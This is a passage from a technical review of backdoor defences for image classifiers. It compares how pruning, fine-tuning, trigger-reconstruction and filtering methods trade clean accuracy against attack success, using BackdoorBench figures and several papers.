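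Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are unusually sensitive to changes in their weights. It gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights w, and solves

$$\min_{m}\Big[\alpha\,L(m\odot w)+(1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w\big)\Big]$$

L is the average penalty on clean images, and δ is the disturbance that does the most harm. The first term keeps the model accurate, and the second shrinks the masks of neurons that cause errors when disturbed. The defender then deletes the neurons with the smallest masks. The full method also disturbs the neurons' biases.

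Other repairs reconstruct a trigger and train the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse does this if its search for an unusually small pattern raises an alarm. I-BAU needs no alarm and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

I-BAU's inner step finds one pattern δ that causes the most errors when added to the clean images. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model labels those images correctly even with δ added. I-BAU works only if the patterns it finds resemble the attacker's trigger closely enough, and C limits how large those patterns can be.

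### NAD leaves FTrojan in place

Wang and colleagues applied NAD to models backdoored with FTrojan, using the network that comes with the NAD program and its default settings.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12% → 78.16% | 99.80% → 99.41% |
| GTSRB | 96.47% → 96.33% | 98.46% → 98.15% |

On CIFAR-10, NAD lowered clean accuracy by three points and left the FTrojan backdoor as strong as before. These results don't show how much clean accuracy a defender would lose by removing FTrojan, because NAD did not remove it.

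Wang and colleagues suggest that a faint, scattered trigger leaves the model's weights close to those of a clean model, so a clean teacher has little to correct. They did not measure the distance between the weights. NAD also fails against a much more visible trigger in the benchmark results below, so faintness can't fully explain its failure.

### The smooth trigger under one protocol

Comparing repairs across papers is difficult because each paper uses its own networks and settings. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), published with the first version of the benchmark, gives results under the same conditions for many attacks, including LF, the smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues.

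The table below shows results for CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, a common convolutional network, at a poisoning rate of 10%. The repairs could use 2,500 clean images, equal to 5% of the training set. Blended is the faint Hello Kitty overlay. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

| Repair | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.32% / 95.03% | 93.47% / 99.92% | 93.19% / 99.28% |
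| Fine-tuning | 89.96% / 1.48% | 92.78% / 96.11% | 92.37% / 78.44% |
| Fine-pruning | 91.31% / 57.13% | 93.17% / 99.26% | 92.90% / 98.97% |
| NAD | 89.87% / 2.14% | 92.17% / 97.69% | 92.37% / 47.83% |
| Neural Cleanse | 89.05% / 1.27% | 93.47% / 99.92% | 91.62% / 1.41% |
| ANP | 84.17% / 0.73% | 86.58% / 2.19% | 85.15% / 0.60% |

Neural Cleanse removed the LF backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points. ANP also removed it but lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. None of the three removed the backdoor, but NAD halved the attack's success rate.

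LF was harder to remove than BadNets but easier than Blended. Fine-tuning and NAD almost eliminated BadNets while lowering clean accuracy by about 1.4 points, whereas only ANP removed Blended. Blended isn't a smooth trigger, so smoothness alone is unlikely to explain why LF is hard to remove. LF and Blended both cover the whole image, while the BadNets patch covers nine pixels.

ANP also reduced clean accuracy by similar amounts for all three triggers, with losses of 7.2 points for BadNets, 6.9 for Blended and 8.0 for LF. Averaged over four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%, the loss was 7.3 points for LF and just under 6 for each of the others. The ranking of the triggers changed from rate to rate, so these figures are weak evidence that removing a smooth trigger reduces accuracy more.

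The LF results also suggest that repair can remove nearly all of the smooth trigger's effect, even though this trigger can mislead a clean classifier. After ANP, the model assigned the target label to only 0.60% of triggered images and labelled 82.72% of them correctly, close to its clean accuracy of 85.15%.

### Starting again from the poisoned data

A defender who still has the training set can train a new model instead of repairing the old one. Wu and colleagues tested four defences of this kind in the same setting. Two, activation clustering and spectral signatures, are meant to filter out poisoned images before retraining. Both left LF with an attack success rate above 98%.

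Anti-backdoor learning isolates the images that the network learns fastest, which are often poisoned, and then trains the model to unlearn them. It cut LF's success rate to 0.21%, but clean accuracy fell 11.5 points to 81.72%.

Decoupling-based defence first trains most of the network without labels, then discards the labels of images that look suspicious. Against LF, it resulted in a clean accuracy of 50.98% and an attack success rate of 99.70%. When the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of the images, the defence cut attack success from 75.09% to 3.63% and kept clean accuracy at 88.95%. The result depends on how well the defence separates poisoned from clean images. If it separates them badly, the model can lose accuracy and still contain the backdoor.

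### Lower poisoning rates

In most of the results for LF, the backdoor was harder to remove when fewer poisoned images supported it. These results are again for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first.

| Repair | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.35% / 98.03% | 93.56% / 86.46% | 93.85% / 75.09% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.21% / 93.62% | 93.35% / 82.54% | 93.62% / 69.64% |
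| Fine-pruning | 93.14% / 98.37% | 93.25% / 86.58% | 93.31% / 74.16% |
| NAD | 92.98% / 94.23% | 93.34% / 84.43% | 93.37% / 71.56% |
| Neural Cleanse | 93.35% / 98.03% | 93.56% / 86.46% | 93.85% / 75.09% |
| ANP | 86.32% / 2.66% | 88.11% / 6.36% | 85.00% / 4.43% |

NAD halved the attack's success at a poisoning rate of 10%, but reduced it by less than four points at the lower rates. Neural Cleanse changed nothing at those rates, presumably because it didn't detect the backdoor. The benchmark used a single random seed for its main results. When Wu and colleagues repeated some experiments with five seeds, they found that Neural Cleanse's detection step was very unstable. Attack success fell sharply in runs that detected the backdoor and stayed high in the others. Neural Cleanse's removal of LF at 10% with little loss of clean accuracy may therefore be partly due to luck.

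In the later version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues suggest why fine-tuning can work better at high poisoning rates. For a clean-label attack called LC, the model backdoored at a 5% poisoning rate already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At a 10% rate, the model classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

The cause in this case is probably simpler. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up exactly 10% of the training set, so a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the set poisons every image of the target class. The model is trained on no clean examples of that class and does badly on it until fine-tuning supplies some.

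The sine-wave attack SIG, also a clean-label attack, fits this account. At a poisoning rate of 10%, fine-tuning cut its success from 98.27% to 2.37% and raised clean accuracy from 84.48% to 90.80%. The starting accuracy is about what a good model would score if it failed on one whole class. At 5%, fine-tuning left attack success at 96.42% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. A repair can thus remove a smooth trigger and improve the model, but only because the poisoning had done so much damage. LF changes labels and leaves most clean target images in place, so this reasoning doesn't explain why NAD did better against LF at 10%.

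### Why fine-tuning often changes too little

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 with the Blended attack and fine-tuned it on 5% clean data for 100 epochs. Attack success fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.44% to 92.48%. The total size of each neuron's weights in the last convolutional layer hardly changed.

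Their explanation is that the model already fits the clean images well, so the penalty on them is small and training makes only small adjustments. None of these images contains the trigger that would expose the backdoor. This could also explain why NAD fails against FTrojan, without assuming that a faint trigger changes the weights only slightly.

How much a small adjustment weakens a backdoor may depend on how steeply the loss on poisoned images rises when the weights change. Wu and colleagues measured this in the 2024 benchmark. The loss rose very steeply for BadNets, but for LF it rose even more gently than the loss on clean images. A small change to the weights should therefore disrupt BadNets more easily than LF, as the fine-tuning results suggest. SSBA, whose trigger varies from image to image, is an exception. Its loss could also rise steeply, yet 74.79% of its attacks still succeeded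 after fine-tuning.

In the 2022 supplement, Wu and colleagues calculated how strongly each Fourier coefficient of an image influences the model's output. Most of the backdoored models in their examples responded strongly to high frequencies, while the LF model responded more to low ones. After fine-tuning, the BadNets model's response shifted back toward low frequencies, which they offer as a reason why fine-tuning removes that backdoor.

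Blended survived fine-tuning better than LF did, although on this view LF should be especially hard to remove, because its trigger shares the low frequencies with ordinary image content. The frequency maps also come from individual example images, so they can't establish how a model behaves across a whole dataset.

### Fine-tuning with disturbed weights

Zhu and colleagues designed a stronger form of fine-tuning, called FT-SAM, after noticing that neurons closely tied to the backdoor tend to have large weights. It solves

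$$\min_w\max_{\epsilon}L(w+\epsilon)\qquad\text{with}\quad \sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{\epsilon_i}{|w_i|}\right)^2}\le\rho$$

At each step, the defender finds a disturbance ε to the weights that raises the loss on clean images, calculates the gradient at the disturbed weights, and uses it to update the original weights. The limit on ε is relative to each weight's size, so large weights can move further. FT-SAM therefore applies the largest disturbances to the neurons that Zhu and colleagues suspect of supporting the backdoor.

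ANP also searches for harmful disturbances to the weights, but it deletes suspect neurons. FT-SAM keeps every neuron and retrains it, so neurons that also help classify ordinary images can still do so. Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM against ten attacks, including LF, and report that it was competitive with the best of seven other defences and often better. They also propose using it after other repairs to recover lost accuracy.

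### How a preset tolerance becomes a reported cost

ANP's large drop in clean accuracy comes partly from how Wu and colleagues set up the benchmark. When deciding how many neurons to prune, they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to 10% of its starting value. The LF model started at 93.19%, so pruning could lower it to 83.87%, and it ended at 85.15%.

The same tolerance applied to every attack. Across the benchmark's eight attacks and four poisoning rates from 0.5% to 10%, ANP's largest relative loss on this network was 9.9%, just inside the tolerance. A tolerance of 2% would have kept the loss on LF below 1.9 points, although the backdoor might then have survived. The reported loss of 8.0 points therefore reflects one stopping rule and may be larger than was needed to remove the backdoor.

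Wu and colleagues also ran ANP on the BadNets model with fixed pruning thresholds. A higher threshold deletes more neurons.

| Pruning threshold | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 91.32% | 95.03% |
| 0.2 | 86.93% | 8.09% |
| 0.3 | 87.46% | 2.87% |
| 0.4 | 85.37% | 1.20% |
| 0.5 | 80.17% | 0.43% |
| 0.6 | 70.27% | 0.07% |

At a threshold of 0.3, ANP removed nearly all of the backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points. On the same model, the tolerance rule had produced 84.17% clean accuracy and 0.73% attack success, which are 3.3 and 2.1 points lower than the results at 0.3. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers clean accuracy by 17 points and attack success by less than three. There are no comparable results across thresholds for LF, so we don't know how much of its 8-point accuracy loss a better threshold would have prevented.

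Fine-pruning had the same 10% tolerance as ANP, but its final accuracy on LF was only 0.3 points below the starting value. Fine-pruning ends with a round of fine-tuning, which can restore accuracy lost in pruning. The tolerance is therefore much easier to see in ANP's final results than in fine-pruning's.

### Varying only the frequency of the trigger

The same series of tests varied the frequency of SIG's sine wave, which is almost a direct test of whether a trigger's frequency affects how much clean accuracy the model loses when the trigger is removed. The last column below uses ANP with a fixed threshold of 0.4.

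| SIG frequency | No repair | After ANP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.75% / 48.31% | 84.60% / 5.80% |
| 2 | 84.65% / 83.22% | 83.23% / 13.64% |
| 3 | 84.55% / 90.11% | 81.74% / 8.00% |
| 4 | 84.47% / 97.16% | 82.87% / 7.59% |
| 5 | 84.52% / 97.18% | 81.36% / 1.98% |

If anything, removing smoother triggers reduced clean accuracy less: the coarsest wave had the smallest drop, 0.2 points, and the finest had the largest, 3.2 points. But the coarsest wave also made the weakest backdoor, and all five waves are coarse compared with the finest pattern a CIFAR-10 image can hold. Clean accuracy was already low before the repair, probably because the attack had poisoned the whole target class, and that low starting point could hide part of the drop.

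Wu and colleagues conclude that higher frequencies make SIG stronger and harder to defend against. These figures fit the claim about strength, but the claim about defense does not hold for ANP, which left the least attack success at the highest frequency.

### Other networks and misleading successes

At a poisoning rate of 10%, LF's attack success after fine-tuning was 78.44% on PreAct-ResNet18, but 62.84% on VGG-19 and 24.54% on MobileNetV3-Large. Fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points on MobileNetV3-Large, compared with 0.8 on PreAct-ResNet18.

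After fine-pruning on MobileNetV3-Large, an attacker using LF could no longer choose the label, but adding the trigger still made the model wrong most of the time. Fine-pruning cut LF's success from 96.63% to 0.60%, and clean accuracy fell only from 82.73% to 82.22%. Those two measures make the repair look almost perfect, but robust accuracy, the share of triggered images labelled correctly, was just 13.33%.

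ANP did not always succeed either. On MobileNetV3-Large with 5% of the images poisoned, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.9 points and left LF's success rate at 93.99%. The benchmark has no ANP results for VGG-19 because its version of the network lacks the normalisation layers that ANP needs.

Fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy most on a vision transformer, where Wu and colleagues kept the settings they had used for convolutional networks. For a BadNets model, attack success fell from 94.11% to 8.81%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.58% to 42.00%. With Blended, clean accuracy fell from 96.47% to 41.36%. They did not test LF on the transformer. On PreAct-ResNet18, fine-tuning had lowered clean accuracy by about one point for the same two triggers, so the triggers can't explain losses of more than 50 points. The settings were probably unsuitable for a transformer.

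### Pushing the target label away

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that focuses on the target label. A trigger works by raising the model's score for that label above all the others. If the label's score on clean images is much lower than the highest score among the other labels, the trigger has to raise it further.

The defender first has to find the target label. The method trains a copy of the model to misclassify clean images until its accuracy is close to chance. This suppresses the ordinary neurons more than the backdoor neurons, so the label the damaged model predicts most often is probably the target. Yang, Xu and colleagues report that this identified the correct label in every test.

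The defender then trains the original model with an extra penalty on clean images from the other classes:

$$\max\big(0,\;z_c-\max_{j\ne c}z_j+m_1\big)$$

Here z_c is the score for the suspected target label c, and the inner maximum is the highest score among the other labels. The penalty is zero only when z_c is at least m₁ = 3 below that maximum. Another penalty discourages mistakes between the remaining classes. During this stage, the model may stop recognising clean images of class c. The defender then deletes the final-layer inputs whose weights for label c changed most, and briefly fine-tunes the model to restore the class.

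Yang, Xu and colleagues tested SIG, but not LF or FTrojan. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. RNP, another pruning method, exposes the backdoor by making the model unlearn clean images and then recover them.

| Repair | SIG | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.39% / 99.73% | 96.57% / 100.00% |
| Fine-pruning | 81.55% / 8.21% | 95.45% / 9.39% |
| NAD | 89.66% / 11.19% | 95.48% / 3.50% |
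| I-BAU | 86.53% / 38.66% | 86.88% / 17.23% |
| RNP | 93.18% / 0.59% | 94.02% / 1.16% |
| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 95.81% / 0.17% | 95.59% / 0.28% |

Logit-Margin Repulsion removed the SIG backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Fine-pruning lowered it by 14.8 points and left more of the backdoor in place. I-BAU lowered it by 9.9 points, and over a third of attacks still worked. The model and trigger were the same each time, so the differences in lost accuracy must come from the repair methods.

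The comparison somewhat favours the new method because its designers ran all the tests. Fine-pruning and NAD largely removed Blended here, but in BackdoorBench its success rate stayed above 97% after either defence. One possible reason is that Yang, Xu and colleagues added their backdoors to models already trained on clean data, and a backdoor learned late may be easier to remove than one learned from the start.

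The defenders also had much less clean data. Yang, Xu and colleagues used 1% of the test set, which for CIFAR-10 is 100 images, compared with 2,500 in BackdoorBench. A repair then has less data for restoring accuracy, which may be why NAD lost 6.7 points on SIG in their tests but only 1.2 in BackdoorBench at a poisoning rate of 5%, though in BackdoorBench it also failed to remove the backdoor. Isolating the effect of the amount of clean data would require running the same repairs on the same backdoored model with different numbers of clean images.

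## Why does removal cost accuracy, and is the cost unavoidable?

Wang and colleagues tested three filters against FTrojan and concluded that there is a fundamental trade-off "for the above defenders", wording that limits the claim to those filters. But a trade-off is fundamental only if no defence could avoid it, and testing three filters can't establish that.

Their figures show that the results depend heavily on the choice of filter. On GTSRB, the 3×3 Wiener filter had higher clean accuracy and lower attack success than both Gaussian and both BM3D settings. Only the 5×5 Wiener filter stopped more attacks, but it lowered attack success by only half a point and accuracy by another 3.1 points. On CIFAR-10, switching from the 3×3 Gaussian filter to the weaker BM3D setting would have raised accuracy by 12.6 points and cut attack success by 10.5. Some of the reported accuracy loss therefore came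 from a poor choice of filter. But CIFAR-10 also shows a real tradeoff, since moving from BM3D to the 3×3 Wiener filter lowers attack success by 6.7 points and accuracy by 12.1.

Clean accuracy can fall for at least four reasons:

- The defence removes frequencies that help to identify the object as well as those that carry the trigger.
- The classifier receives images unlike those in its training set.
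- A defence that looks for a local patch cuts out part of the object instead.
- A repair changes neurons that the model uses for ordinary images as well as for the trigger.

### A blur weakens trigger and content alike

The simple blur from the discussion of input cleaning, with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 along each axis, has this effect on one of the DCT's cosine waves:

$$\tfrac14\cos(\theta-\varphi)+\tfrac12\cos\theta+\tfrac14\cos(\theta+\varphi)=\cos^2\!\frac{\varphi}{2}\,\cos\theta$$

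Here θ is the angle inside the cosine at a given pixel, and φ = πu/M is the increase in that angle from one pixel to the next. The factor cos²(φ/2) is exact even at the borders if the filter repeats the edge pixel, because each wave is symmetric about the edge of the image. The share of a coefficient that remains is the product of the factors for the two axes. In a 32 by 32 image, the blur keeps 98% of C(2,2). Of the two coefficients that FTrojan uses, it keeps 30% of C(15,15) and almost nothing of C(31,31).

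The blur multiplies the whole coefficient by a factor h, so the photograph's contribution C_f and the trigger's contribution C_t shrink by the same proportion, and C_f + C_t becomes hC_f + hC_t. A trigger at (2,2) would lose only 2% of its strength, while the photograph would lose most of its finest detail. This is why LFBA can still work after a filter that ruins clean accuracy.

The same equation shows that a mild blur can destroy only a limited amount of information. None of the factors is zero, so in exact arithmetic one could undo the blur completely. But rounding the blurred image to whole brightness levels loses information, because it adds an error of about 0.3 to each coefficient. The blur shrinks a coefficient of 30 at (15,15) to 9, which is still far above that error, but it shrinks a coefficient of the same size at (31,31) to 0.0002, which is too small to recover after rounding.

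Much of a photograph's middle-frequency content therefore survives the blur in a weaker form. A network trained on sharp images has learned to respond to that content at full strength, but a network trained on blurred images could learn to amplify it. It could also learn to amplify the trigger, because the blur weakens trigger and content by the same proportion at each frequency. The weakest Gaussian blur that Yang and colleagues tried left a third of the Checkerboard trigger's strength, and attack success on CIFAR-10 stayed at 96%. If they trained on blurred images, as their accuracy figures suggest, the network may have adapted in this way. Stronger blurs did stop the attack, so a network can make up for only a limited amount of weakening.

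Setting coefficients to zero, unlike shrinking them, leaves nothing to amplify, so the defender permanently loses any class information at those frequencies.

### The same filters on four backdoored models

In *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, a 3×3 Gaussian filter lowered the clean accuracy of the BadNets and FTrojan models by almost the same amount, 25 to 26 points. If FTrojan's trigger were responsible for the loss, the BadNets model should have lost less. Clean accuracy is measured on images without a trigger, so the filter had no trigger to remove in either case.

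Other filters give similar results. The table compares the average accuracy loss over all eight cleaning settings with the average attack success that remained.

| Backdoor | Average loss of clean accuracy | Average attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 20.9 points | 73.97% |
| FTrojan | 20.8 points | 9.83% |
| LFBA, low frequencies only | 20.0 points | 94.06% |
| LFBA, all frequencies | 18.4 points | 9.04% |

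The frequency of the trigger does not explain the accuracy loss. Attack success after cleaning ranged from 9% to 94%, but the accuracy losses differed by only 2.5 points. For single filters, the BadNets and FTrojan losses differed by up to 4.7 points, with neither consistently larger. The FTrojan results for BM3D are doubtful because they appear to be copied from earlier ones, but even without BM3D, the average losses for the two attacks are only 0.2 points apart.

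All four models contain a backdoor, however, so the table would look the same if every kind of poisoning made a classifier more sensitive to blurring. Testing a model that was never poisoned would identify the cause, which would be the filter if that model also lost about 20 points and backdoors in general if it lost much less.

Published work contains parts of this control. Hammoud and Ghanem include an unpoisoned model in one of their graphs for JPEG compression, but not for blurring. *On the Performance of Convolutional Neural Networks under High and Low Frequency* (2020) describes a suitable blurring test, without backdoors, that applies Gaussian filters of three strengths and six widths, from two to seven pixels, to the CIFAR-10 test images. Running backdoored and unpoisoned copies of the same network on the blurred images would complete the comparison.

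The closest existing result is from Li and colleagues, who found a gap of 1.4 to 3.5 points between FTrojan and unpoisoned models trained on compressed images. If blurring has a similar effect, poisoning adds a few points to the accuracy loss rather than twenty.

The Checkerboard experiments allow another partial check. Yang and colleagues' backdoored CIFAR-10 model was as accurate after the defender removed the finest 8×8 frequencies (94.90%) as an unpoisoned model was on unfiltered images (94.14%). Removing those frequencies also stopped nearly all attacks. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the cleaned model scored 68.85% and the unpoisoned one 70.34%, so the attack and defence together lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

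### Unfamiliar images or lost information?

Let A(train, test) be the accuracy of a model that trains on one kind of image and is tested on another. The loss from blurring only the test images has two parts:

$$\begin{aligned}A(\text{sharp},\text{sharp})-A(\text{sharp},\text{blurred})={}&\big[A(\text{sharp},\text{sharp})-A(\text{blurred},\text{blurred})\big]\\&+\big[A(\text{blurred},\text{blurred})-A(\text{sharp},\text{blurred})\big]\end{aligned}$$

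The first bracket is the accuracy a model loses even when it trains on blurred images, mainly because some information is missing or harder to use. The second is the accuracy lost by testing a model on a kind of image it never saw in training, which a defender can avoid by retraining on blurred images.

No backdoor study discussed here measures all three quantities, but two sets of results allow a rough estimate. Accuracy fell by 20 to 26 points in the LFBA experiments, which blurred only the test images, and by 1.5 points in the work of Yang and colleagues, who probably blurred the training images too. If the experiments were comparable, missing information would account for less than a tenth of the LFBA loss. But the networks differed, and the strength of the blur may have too, so the true share could be considerably larger.

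*Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* (2023) addresses the same problem on ImageNet. Filtering only the test images makes them inconsistent with the training images, so its experiments also retrain the network from scratch on low-pass-filtered images. The paper concludes that ordinary networks either don't fully use low and middle frequencies or perform poorly when high frequencies are missing. Either way, a network trained on sharp images classifies blurred ones less accurately than the remaining information would allow.

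Retraining on filtered images doesn't recover all the lost accuracy. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares networks without backdoors on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. As the low-pass filter became stronger, accuracy fell faster on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN, both for networks trained on ordinary images and for new networks trained on the filtered ones. Unfamiliarity with filtered images can't explain the result for the new networks. The paper's explanation is that the information needed to recognise CIFAR-10 objects is spread over the spectrum, whereas for house numbers it lies mostly in the low frequencies.

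The filter tests on FTrojan fit this explanation. The 3×3 Gaussian filter lowered the backdoored model's accuracy by 16.3 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 5.8 on GTSRB, although the images are the same size. Traffic signs, like house numbers, consist of large, simple shapes designed to be legible from a distance.

Training also affects how much a network depends on fine detail. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), networks trained on adversarially altered images did better than ordinary networks on low-pass images and worse on high-pass ones. A defender who expects to filter images could therefore prepare the classifier with adversarial training, although this can itself reduce accuracy.

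The effect of training time is less clear. In *EfficientTrain* (2022), low-pass filtering the validation images did not lower accuracy early in training, which suggests that networks come to rely on fine detail later. This agrees with Rao and colleagues' view that networks fit coarse content first. But *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) found that a ResNet-200 relied more on high frequencies when its training stopped early than when it ran to completion. It also found that ResNet-6, a much shallower network, relied on them more than ResNet-200 did. The two studies used different measures, so they may not directly contradict each other. Both imply that the accuracy lost to a given blur depends partly on the classifier.

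### Why image size matters

The tests behind the claim of a fundamental trade-off used images only 32 pixels wide, where a blur is especially destructive. A pattern with 15 half-waves across the picture in each direction keeps 30% of its strength under the simple blur when the picture is 32 pixels wide, and 98% when it is 224 pixels wide. A larger picture doesn't protect FTrojan's trigger in this way, because the attacker writes it into blocks 32 pixels wide.

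ImageNet classifiers also seem to rely relatively little on the frequencies where this trigger lies. *Frequency and Scale Perspectives of Feature Extraction* found that accuracy rose quickly as a filter let through low and middle frequencies, but slowly once the cutoff passed a radius of 56 in the Fourier spectrum. In an image 224 pixels wide, FTrojan's middle-frequency component makes about 52 cycles in each direction, which puts it at a radius of about 74. Its other component is much further out. A filter that removes everything beyond 56 should therefore remove most of the trigger while lowering accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues built FTrojan models for large images too, but they report filter results only for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

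The Checkerboard results only partly support the argument about image size. JPEG compression at quality 50 lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on the ImageNet subset, and a 5×5 mean filter lowered it by 6.1 and 2.4. But a 3×3 Gaussian blur with σ = 1.0 lowered accuracy slightly more on the ImageNet subset (2.3 points) than on CIFAR-10 (1.5). Distinguishing 100 classes may depend more on fine texture than distinguishing ten, and the two datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of size. Shrinking the same photographs to several sizes and applying one filter to all of them would be a better test.

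### Cutting out the wrong content

Februus's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to near chance after the FTrojan attack, but this has little to do with frequency. *Februus* (2019) reports that the defence cut attack success from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets, with no loss of performance on cleaned images, whether or not those images had contained a trigger. Even if those results are somewhat flattering, they are far from near-chance accuracy.

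The method's designers tested it on the kind of trigger it can cut out. When a trigger fills the picture, the repair still reduces accuracy by the full amount but does very little to remove the backdoor.

A defender can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by testing the defended model on clean images. A hundred labelled images would be enough to reveal a fall from 86% to about 11%. The defender could then turn the defence off, which would restore the lost accuracy but would not stop the backdoor.

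### Weights that serve both tasks

Model repair doesn't change the images, so it removes no class information from them. For a given network, weights without the backdoor usually exist with little or no loss of accuracy, because training on unpoisoned data produces them. On CIFAR-10, the FTrojan network was only about one point less accurate than the same network trained without the backdoor. A repair that lowers accuracy by eight points has failed to find such weights. It may have too few clean images, or it may use an unsuitable method or stopping rule. The loss is therefore avoidable in principle, though avoiding it can be very difficult in practice.

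Pruning can lower accuracy without removing a frequency backdoor. Hammoud and Ghanem deleted the neurons that responded least to clean images, and their backdoor kept working even after clean accuracy had dropped considerably. They suggest that a faint frequency trigger becomes embedded in most of the network's weights instead of in a few neurons. In the LFBA experiments, attack success stayed above clean accuracy on three datasets however many neurons the researchers pruned. Neither result proves that the backdoor is spread over most of the weights, because a backdoor that used only a few neurons would also survive pruning if ordinary images activated those neurons strongly. Under either explanation, the defender would have to damage useful neurons to reach the backdoor by this method.

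Yang and colleagues write that no defence consistently removed their backdoor without a substantial loss of usefulness, which sounds like evidence of a trade-off. But most of the repairs they tested on CIFAR-10 changed very little:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 95.72% |
| ANP | 94.15% | 95.51% |
| FT-SAM | 94.54% | 94.81% |
| D3, which pushes the weights away from their starting values | 93.85% | 95.61% |
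| Anti-backdoor learning | 91.37% | 97.63% |

The first three repairs lost almost no accuracy but barely reduced the attack's success. Anti-backdoor learning lowered accuracy by about three points, and the attack became slightly more successful. None of these defenses traded accuracy for security. The results are evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, but they don't measure how much accuracy a defender would lose by removing it.

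Some defences raise accuracy, so removing a backdoor does not always reduce it. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) report in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that training with CutMix greatly weakened a backdoor and increased validation accuracy by 9%. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion.

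The gain probably reflects CutMix's usual benefits, so an unpoisoned model trained the same way might do even better. CutMix might also be less effective against triggers that fill the picture, because a pasted rectangle would carry part of the pattern with it. FTrojan worked on large photographs with the trigger in only 9 of 49 blocks, which suggests that part of a pattern can be enough.

### When the trade-off would be real

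Suppose the defender knows exactly how an attack works. For any image z, let P(z) be the probability of z among clean images of the target class, and Q(z) its probability among triggered images of other classes. A system that sees only z must give the same answer in both cases, so it is bound to be wrong in one of them. If the two kinds of image are equally common, the average error over them is at least

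$$\frac12\sum_z \min\big(P(z),Q(z)\big)$$

No defence can avoid this part of the accuracy loss, but it is large only if triggered images closely resemble clean images of the target class. FTrojan adds 30 to a colour coefficient that is close to zero in most photographs, so there should be almost no overlap between the two. A defender who knew the pattern could subtract it and recover nearly the whole picture.

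To create a large overlap, the attacker would have to make a dog image with the trigger look like a ship, and a person would then see a ship too. A faint trigger can come close to this only by using features that matter much more to the classifier than to people. The smooth trigger of Zeng and colleagues is a candidate, because they searched for a pattern that already misleads a clean classifier. Making a model ignore that pattern could also make it ignore features it uses for ordinary images. In one BackdoorBench test, however, Neural Cleanse removed this backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.6 points.

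The Fourier heatmap attack may be another case in which removing the trigger unavoidably reduces accuracy. When Hammoud and Ghanem poisoned 1% of their ImageNet training images, a trigger in the frequencies to which a clean network was most sensitive succeeded 87.74% of the time. Triggers in random frequencies succeeded 54% to 57% of the time, and those in the least sensitive frequencies 23% or less, although the triggers also differed in strength. They attribute this to the network's reliance on its most sensitive frequencies for its ordinary task. If they are right, a defence that erased those frequencies would also erase information the network needs to classify clean images.

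But a heatmap measures the effect of disturbing a frequency, which may differ from the effect of removing it. Hammoud and Ghanem note that the random and least sensitive choices generally include low frequencies, which suggests that the most sensitive frequencies lie mainly in finer detail. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues set the finest quarter of the coefficients to zero and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. A network can evidently be sensitive to some frequencies and still classify almost as accurately without them.

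*What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) gives an example of a network relying on frequencies it may not need. A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes was tested on images reduced to the 1% of frequencies that mattered most for the class "container ship". It still recognised 94% of the container ships, but it also gave that label to 64% of the other images. If the classes were equally common, only about 14% of the images it labelled as container ships would have been container ships. The network relied heavily on frequencies that, by themselves, did little to distinguish one class from another. Training it to use other features as well might make it possible to remove those frequencies without losing accuracy.

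Taking a trigger from the target class doesn't necessarily protect it from filtering either. Rao and colleagues built one from the low-frequency content of target-class images, but wrote it into the middle and high frequencies of the images they poisoned. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on several datasets and models. A low-pass filter weakens those frequencies, even though the trigger's values come from features that describe the class.

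The trade-off is most likely to be real when the defender can only filter images and doesn't know which frequencies the attacker used. LFBA uses three coefficients chosen from about the lowest 18% of the spectrum. To be sure of removing them, the defender would have to remove that whole region, which holds most of a photograph's energy and the coarse content from which networks generalise best. None of the filters in the LFBA experiments came close to removing the whole region, even those that lowered clean accuracy by about 40 points.

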